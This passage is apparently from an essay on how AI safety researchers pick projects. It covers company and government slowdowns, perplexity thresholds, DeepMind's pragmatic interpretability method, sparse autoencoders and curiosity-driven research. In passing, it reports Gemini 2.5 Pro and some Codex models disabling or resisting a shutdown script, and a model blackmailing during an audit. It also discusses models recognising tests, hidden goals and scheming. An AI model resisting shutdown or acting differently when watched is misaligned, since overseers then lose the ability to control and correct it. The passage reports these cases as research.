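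Anthropic's record before November is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. But it also held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei later said had probably lost it much of a several-month lead. It had little lead when it announced the latest delay in November. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and was slightly behind on another. That makes the delay more impressive, though a company may find it easier to give up six weeks than six months.

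OpenAI has also slowed down, pausing training in August and September. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says the company wants common standards so that developers can be careful without falling behind competitors.

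These pauses show that the two companies will pause for weeks, and sometimes months, without a law requiring it, but they are poor evidence that either would pause for years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race too, and that the safety standard it wants them to copy is far too low.

### What governments have done

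A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead if it doesn't want to be overtaken. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States and its allies. By his estimate, then, American companies could gain at most about a year by themselves. To gain more, they would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

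Amodei supports restrictions on chip exports and better protection against theft of models, but he also wants the United States and China to coordinate on safety. These aims may conflict, since China has less reason to trust a proposal to slow down from people who are trying to limit its access to chips.

The first reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

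Later in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the hotline. The hotline could help the governments avoid misunderstandings after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Talks about incidents may make later talks about limits easier, though neither government has promised any.

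The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed that month, is also weak evidence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. States have led on AI regulation so far, but Lotz notes that power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. So a federal waiting period is more plausible than it looked in September, though the president's position makes it unlikely for now.

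Lifland doubts that domestic measures could be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take, because a year or two is enough only if researchers are already fairly close.

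### What each kind of slowdown would need

The rules that governments or companies choose would also affect which technical projects are useful. OpenAI proposes that developers show they have adequate safeguards before they pass agreed thresholds of capability. To help set the thresholds, it suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then

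perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely continuations each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on the text used and gives little direct evidence of danger. Two models could predict text equally well even if later training had made one much better at hacking. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations too, and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Researchers could support this system by finding out which measurements predict dangerous abilities and by making tests and monitoring harder for a model to fool.

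Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. He thinks regulators should be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputes about individual cases because the science of risk assessment is still poor. A cap would depend less on that science, but someone would have to measure the computing power and check that companies weren't hiding any. A waiting period would need similar checks on how companies use their new models. Work on verification could therefore be useful even without an agreement between countries, though a project designed for inspecting foreign data centres might need changes.

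### Events that would change the estimate

Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Extending it while rivals kept training would be good evidence that a company can give up more than a few weeks. Starting training on time would show little unless outside evaluators confirmed that the company had met its own standard.

A law that made every leading American company wait at least 60 days, and let inspectors check, would show that binding restraint is possible. An agreement that let the United States and China verify limits on each other's training would be much stronger evidence. Only something on that scale could provide the six or seven extra years that made theory the better choice in the example with M = 3.

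Other events would suggest that buying time won't work. Chinese models might catch up, leaving American companies no lead to use. A company that paused might fall behind and say it wouldn't pause again. Congress might override state rules without setting limits of its own. The worst sign would be if an AI incident far more harmful than the Hugging Face breach still led to no binding limits, since supporters of buying time often expect such warnings to change minds. After that, someone who had chosen verification would have good reason to switch to methods that a small team inside a company could use within months.

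## Ways to choose a project while the goal is disputed

Most of the events that could settle these questions are months or years away, so a researcher who needs a project now has to choose before they happen. The researcher could work towards an intermediate goal that people with different end goals would all welcome, or rely on the field as a whole to cover every goal. They could also follow their curiosity and ignore the dispute, or put off the choice until they have thought harder about the goal.

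### Working from a shared intermediate goal

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team distinguishes focused projects from exploratory ones. A focused project goes from a theory of change to a North Star (the team's name for an intermediate goal) and then to a proxy task, which the researcher works on until something succeeds.

In one project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang started from the problem that training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training. Their North Star was to control what a model learns despite such cues. For the proxy task, they trained a model on data in which every example contained a cue and tried, without changing the data, to stop the model from learning it. After several ideas failed, they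 succeeded by removing the unwanted concept from the model's internal activity during training.

An exploratory project starts with a setting. The team looks for "robustly useful" settings, which seem worth studying from several points of view and don't depend on one theory of change. Its examples include models that reason at length before answering, and real cases of deception by deployed models. It leaves out very small models and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, because a finding there may be specific to that setting. It still supports some projects of that kind but wants a more convincing North Star and proxy task for them.

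The team then follows its curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, stopping every few days to ask what it has found. At the end, it looks for a proxy task that would confirm the finding and moves on if it can't find one. It allows one extension, also with a deadline.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, for instance, compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model could also backtrack fairly well. This suggested that reasoning training might mainly have taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial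 part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of this test only after noticing the pattern, which the method allows.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team proposes an intermediate goal that people with different end goals could share. If a model does something harmful, such as putting a security hole into monitoring code, researchers should be able to find out whether it was scheming or just confused. Developers need to know because the two problems need different fixes. The team adds that the work is useful even to people who want AI progress to pause, since governments will need rigorous evidence before they react to a warning. Anyone who delegates research to AI systems would also want the answer before trusting the model again. It is less certain that the work would help with superintelligence, because a much cleverer schemer might leave no evidence.

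The team has tried this on an easier case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had asked it to let the shutdown happen. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When the researchers wrote that shutdown took priority over all else, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

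Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #145*, calls the choice between scheming and confusion "a remarkably confused question", because the boundary is much less solid than it looks. One reply accepts that the question is complicated but holds that some bad outcomes point to a system pursuing a goal and others don't. The shutdown case partly supports both views. One clear instruction removed the behaviour, which suggests confusion. But a model that disables a script to finish its maths is also pursuing a goal, even if the goal is innocent.

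The main weakness of a shared intermediate goal is that people may mean different things by it. A developer wants an explanation of last week's incident, while a researcher aiming at superintelligence wants a method that still works when the model tries to mislead the investigators, and so needs a harder proxy task. Completing the developer's version can do little for the researcher. People may also settle for a project that is second best for everybody, as the tests project was in the invented scores.

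### The reversal on sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team adopted this method partly because of a year it thinks it used badly. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the tool that Anthropic's auditors later used to find readable components in Sonnet 4.5. If x is the list of numbers that describes a model's internal activity at one moment, a sparse autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

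Each d is a fixed direction that researchers hope stands for one concept, and each f gives how strongly that concept is present. A common version learns the directions by minimising

|x − x̂|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The squared term penalises error, and the other term pushes most of the f's to zero so that only a few concepts are left to read. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for readability.

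The team measured its progress by how small it could make the error at a given level of readability, and it found designs that reduced the error. But it didn't know which tasks a smaller error would make possible, and an error of zero, though it would have been wonderful, seemed highly unrealistic. Larger autoencoders also kept capturing new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, with no sign that this would end. Nanda, who leads the team, doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year.

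He learned more once the team tried the tool on specific tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget things. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better.

But the autoencoders were good at finding things that nobody was looking for. In one project, researchers studying false statements by models found components that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a given person or thing. They could adjust these components to make the model invent facts about something unfamiliar, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. So although the team gave autoencoders a lower priority, it did not call them useless.

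The case shows that proxy tasks can change the minds of people who have worked on a method for a year. It is weaker evidence that these were the right tasks. Simple methods may do better today because most tests involve concepts that people can already name, such as "this is a test". If stronger models rely on concepts that nobody has named, tools for discovering them could become much more important.

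### Whether the measure replaces the aim

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that the DeepMind approach tries to judge research both by whether it reveals something real about how a model works and by whether it improves a chosen number, such as how often a model deceives people. Research on a model's internals takes more resources than methods that ignore them, yet it has to beat those methods on the chosen number. The research that survives will then be the research that did so, whether or not anyone understands models better. Yogesh would rather have researchers commit to one aim or the other.

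The essay's example is a tool in which one language model describes a second model's internal activity in words. Its makers acknowledge that the description could include things that aren't in the activity. The tool might improve a safety score and still be wrong about what the second model was thinking.

The history of sparse autoencoders is evidence against part of this criticism. Researchers trying to understand models relied on reconstruction error, and it too had stopped tracking their aim. They noticed this only when they tried practical tasks, so giving up such tasks wouldn't have prevented the problem.

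Some proxy tasks also test understanding directly. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. But the DeepMind team points out that these researchers had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. Developers of a model that is really scheming might have no such documents.

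The charge is more serious when researchers adjust their method to improve the number they want to learn from. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, anyone could have raised the rate of misbehaviour by making the model worse. Jack Lindsey worked only on suppressing the model's awareness of tests, and measured the rate of misbehaviour without trying to raise it. This still left room for judgement, because several interventions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, and the researchers had to explore further to understand what was happening.

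Whether a project has drifted can also depend on the end goal. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, worries that work on test awareness could turn into producing evidence to convince politicians and company leaders. That would be a distraction for someone who wants to fix misaligned models, but it may be the whole purpose for someone who wants to buy time.

The critics are right about projects where nobody rechecks the measure. The DeepMind team tells researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could mislead them, and to replace it when it stops tracking the North Star. This is sensible, but people are least likely to do it when their scores are rising. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position, that the pragmatic approach and the ambition to understand networks fully are each partly right. It agrees with the pragmatists that research has to stay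 grounded in how models actually behave.

### Spreading the field's effort

People don't have to agree on a goal if the field can work on all of them. Suppose a goal has weight w, and that n researchers working on it produce w√n units of value. Because of the square root, a goal needs four times as many people to get twice as much done. One more person then adds about

w / (2√n)

The field does best when adding one more person would bring the same gain for every goal, since otherwise it could gain by moving somebody. That makes the number of people on a goal, n, proportional to the square of the goal's weight, w². With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so 100 people divide into about 53, 30, 13 and 3.

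| How 100 people divide | Total value |
|---|---|
| 53, 30, 13 and 3 (rounded) | 5.48 |
| 40, 30, 20 and 10, matching the weights | 5.38 |
| 25 on each goal | 5.00 |
| All 100 on the goal with the most weight | 4.00 |

Putting everyone on the most likely goal loses 27% of the possible value, while dividing people in proportion to the goals' weights loses less than 2%. If 40 people believe in one goal, 30 in another, and so on, and each person works on the goal they believe in, the field ends up close to the best division without anyone planning it. This fails when one goal becomes fashionable, or when most of the money comes from funders who share one view.

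The result depends heavily on the square root. If n researchers produced w × n^0.9, so that the value of adding people fell more slowly, the best division would put about 95 of the 100 researchers on the top goal. If a goal needs a team of ten before it produces anything, three people working on it would produce nothing. Nobody has measured which of these assumptions is closest to the truth for alignment research. The formula also assumes that the goals don't interfere with one another, but work towards automated research may speed up the development of systems that people aiming for more time want to delay.

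None of this is a reason for one person to divide their time between goals. A single researcher adds too little to a goal to reach diminishing returns, so splitting a year between two goals achieves no more than spending the whole year on the better one. They would also have to learn two subjects. If it takes a year to become useful in either area, someone with five years has four productive years if they choose one area, but only three if they choose both.

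A specialist should work on the goal where one more person would add the most, which depends on how many people already work on each goal. Suppose the field has put 80 people on the top goal, and 10, 6 and 4 on the others. By the formula, one more person would add about 0.022 to the top goal but 0.047 to the goal with weight 0.3. So a researcher can think one goal is the most important and still have good reason to work on another.

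When researchers are already well distributed across a field, one more person would add the same amount in any area, so the choice of project depends on comparative advantage. Suppose the field needs one person on theory and one on tests. Ana could produce 10 units of theory or 8 of tests in a year, and Ben could produce 3 of theory or 6 of tests. Ana is better at both, but she should work on theory and leave the tests to Ben, because together they would then produce 16 units, compared with 11 if they swapped.

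Nanda's team applies this by listing everything that might help, then narrowing the list. It first keeps what seems necessary for advanced AI to go well, then what interpretability researchers are unusually good at, and finally what the team can study on today's models. Nanda thinks these researchers are good at working with models' internals and at long, careful investigations of why a model did something. A project can use those strengths even if nobody would call it interpretability.

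The weakness of spreading effort is that it requires knowing how many people already work in each area. The DeepMind team argues that the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because it expects curiosity-driven science to attract more people than its value justifies. But the team also says it is "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious interpretability really is overcrowded. Existing surveys don't show how many people support each end goal either. And if hundreds of people follow the same advice to move into a neglected area, it will soon stop being neglected.

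### Letting curiosity choose

Ngo, who brought up Newton and Darwin in a comment on the DeepMind post, objects to the choice of measure. He also distrusts thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years, because he believes important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity.

He later divided the field's work into efforts that pay off mainly through politics, engineering that makes models better aligned, and science. He wants more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks that if such work succeeds, people will know in advance that it has. Agent foundations and interpretability seem to him almost the only robustly good parts of AI safety.

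Rohin Shah, who led Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety, replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress in the world comes through what Ngo had called marginalist approaches, meaning modest improvements that don't depend on a deep theory. He wanted Ngo to acknowledge that many people think such work can reduce the risk substantially. Shah also said that he believes in logistic success curves, which have the form

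P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here P is the chance of a good outcome, and x combines everything that affects it. If P is 50%, raising x by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. If P is 1%, the same increase adds only 0.1 points. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, and Shah found it odd that someone who doesn't think catastrophe is nearly certain sees so little value in ordinary improvements.

Ngo answered that engineering can reduce the risk only with luck, and can easily do harm. Shah said he would give any part of the field, including the scientific part, at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expects the total effect of engineering to be clearly good. So they mainly disagree about whether people can tell which changes are improvements. The logistic curve can't settle that, because it shows the value of a change in x only once its direction is known. Shah himself listed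 an inability to recognise improvements as one way to make Ngo's position consistent, though he considered that view exotic.

Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they concede that some people should do it and that the largest discoveries may come from it. If a curiosity-driven project has a 1% chance of being worth 500 ordinary projects, it is worth five of them on average. A researcher who completes 20 such projects has an 18% chance of at least one success, while 100 such researchers can expect about 20 successes in total. The field therefore has more reason to want this work done than any one researcher has to do it. But the 1% and the 500 are guesses, and anyone who estimates them from famous discoveries will set them too high.

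*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how Galileo built a telescope with Murano glass in 1609 and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were not yet visible to the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no such practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added context about the dispute over Copernicus. The corrected story is better advice, but it is also closer to the DeepMind method. In it, Galileo had a new instrument, an important open question and a chance of seeing something relevant to that question.

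Lindsey's team at Anthropic comes closer to choosing projects purely out of curiosity. One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" After a month or two without a definite goal, the researchers found that the main direction of variation in the activity they were studying seemed to represent the assistant character. That suggested a practical test of whether holding the model firmly to this character would make its safeguards harder to break. A strict two-week limit might well have ended the project before this finding. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has good taste in problems and is among the first to examine new frontier models, advantages most researchers can't count on.

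Wei Dai, replying to Ngo, shares his kind of curiosity but asked whether it had also driven the AI progress that now worries people. He thinks some of his own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, may have done more harm than good. Part of his concern comes from his argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving a legible safety problem can do harm. A problem is legible if company leaders and officials understand it and are unlikely to deploy a system until it is solved. Solving it can therefore lead them to deploy a system that still has problems they can't see. A researcher who picks problems because they are interesting may never ask whether those problems are legible.

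The record of interpretability research supports both sides. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field with examples of discoveries that led to better models. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus invented a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. More recently, researchers discovered induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern, and this led to improvements in a different type of model. These cases show that trying to understand networks can be useful in ways nobody planned. But they mostly made models more capable, which is what worries Wei Dai.

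Ngo replied that AI researchers spent the field's first few decades trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning advanced by putting that aside in favour of measurable scores. If so, curiosity isn't to blame for the current danger. He conceded that it is easy to make history fit a theory in hindsight, and suggested checking whether researchers had resisted deep learning because it explained so little about thought, which he hadn't done. Wei Dai's argument about legible problems doesn't depend on the answer. It also applies to goal-driven research, perhaps with more force, because a good proxy task is easy to see and measure.

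### Settling the goal first

A researcher could instead study the dispute until one goal looks clearly better than the others. This is worth doing if the answer could change what they work on and finding it would leave enough time to do that work.

Take the researcher who was evenly split between aligning superintelligence and automated research. In the invented scores, their best choice was the grading project, with an average of 6.5. If they could find out for certain which goal mattered more, they would choose the project that scored 9 for it. Suppose they have 24 months in total and a project's value is proportional to the time they spend on it. They should then be willing to spend up to 6.7 months on the question, because

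9 × (24 − 6.7) / 24 ≈ 6.5

Few people will reach certainty. If their conclusion had a 70% chance of being right, acting on it would give an average score of 7.35, and it would be worth spending at most 2.8 months on the question. At 55%, the limit would be about three days. Whether the time is well spent therefore depends largely on whether the researcher has a useful way to spend it, such as reading the strongest case against their own view or asking people with experience of how companies make these decisions. Going over the same arguments again probably won't help.

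Suppose someone is unsure whether to prioritize present deployments or more time, and their skills suit only the theory and tests projects. The tests project scores 6 for present deployments and 5 for more time, while the theory project scores 0 and 1. The tests project scores higher on both goals, so working out which goal is right wouldn't help with this choice. The same is true of many early decisions. For example, a student considering a month's practice in running experiments on language models will need that skill for the agents, grading and tests projects, and can choose between them later.

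One person's work on settling the goal can help other researchers too. If a careful argument about whether people can check AI-written research changed the plans of 50 researchers, it could be worth years of one person's time. But all 50 would then share any mistake in the argument, and the field would lose some of the protection it gets from disagreement.

The weakness of this approach is that thinking alone may not settle much. The disputes over transfer and over checking AI's research depend on experiments that nobody has finished, and the dispute over time depends partly on what governments will do. People may also agree on all the facts and still disagree about how to weigh present harms against future ones. A researcher who waits for all of this to be settled could wait their whole career. So it makes sense to limit the time spent on the question of goals too, and to return to it when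 there is new evidence.

However, waiting can be the right decision for a particular project. The DeepMind team thinks it is extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in numbers rather than readable text, but finds this hard to study productively now because nobody knows what future models of this kind will look like. When proxy tasks are that poor, the team would usually work on something else until better ones appear.

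### What a supervisor can do

Students usually get their first project from a supervisor, so they may adopt the supervisor's end goal without noticing. A supervisor can prevent this by saying what the project is for. "Work on tests that models can't recognise" sounds like neutral advice. If the supervisor adds that governments need such tests before they can write rules, a student who doubts that governments will act can see exactly where they disagree. It also helps to describe the project's intended result in narrow terms, as Jha and colleagues recommend.

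In its post, the DeepMind team is open about the beliefs behind its advice. It thinks the main priority is for advanced AI to go well and that research should pay off within about ten years. It gives extra weight to the possibility that such AI arrives in two to five years, and says that readers who are confident of much longer timelines won't share some of its urgency. Bau is similarly open about his laboratory's priorities. He sorts its research questions into three groups: how to detect when an AI system's output differs from its internal knowledge, how to help people understand more in a world full of AI, and what thinking is. He considers the second group the most important and says the field does too little work on it.

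A supervisor can also ask how useful the project would be under a different end goal. Suppose a student wants to spend a year training agents not to take unauthorised actions. This is reasonable for someone who cares about present deployments, though companies have already moved many people onto the problem. Someone who cares about superintelligence would ask whether the training had removed the agents' tendency to take such actions or only taught them to recognise when they were being watched. The student could test this by varying the evidence the agents get about how closely they are monitored. If the test takes two weeks, it is probably worth adding, since it makes the results useful to more people.

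Often a project would be nearly worthless under another goal, and no small addition would change that. This isn't a reason to drop it. A specialist's project will often look poor from some points of view, and reshaping it to address every objection may leave it useful to no one. But the student should know which goal they are betting on and whether they agree with that bet.

Supervisors should also allow for differences between their position and the student's. Someone at an AI company may have early access to new models and be able to explore them without a plan, while a student elsewhere may have a small budget and a year to produce something. The DeepMind team often suggests that people early in their careers choose a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then decide whether to keep it. When they choose the task, the supervisor and student can also write down the end goal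 and what would make them change it. If the student comes to favour another goal halfway through the year, they can then work out which parts of the project are still worth finishing.
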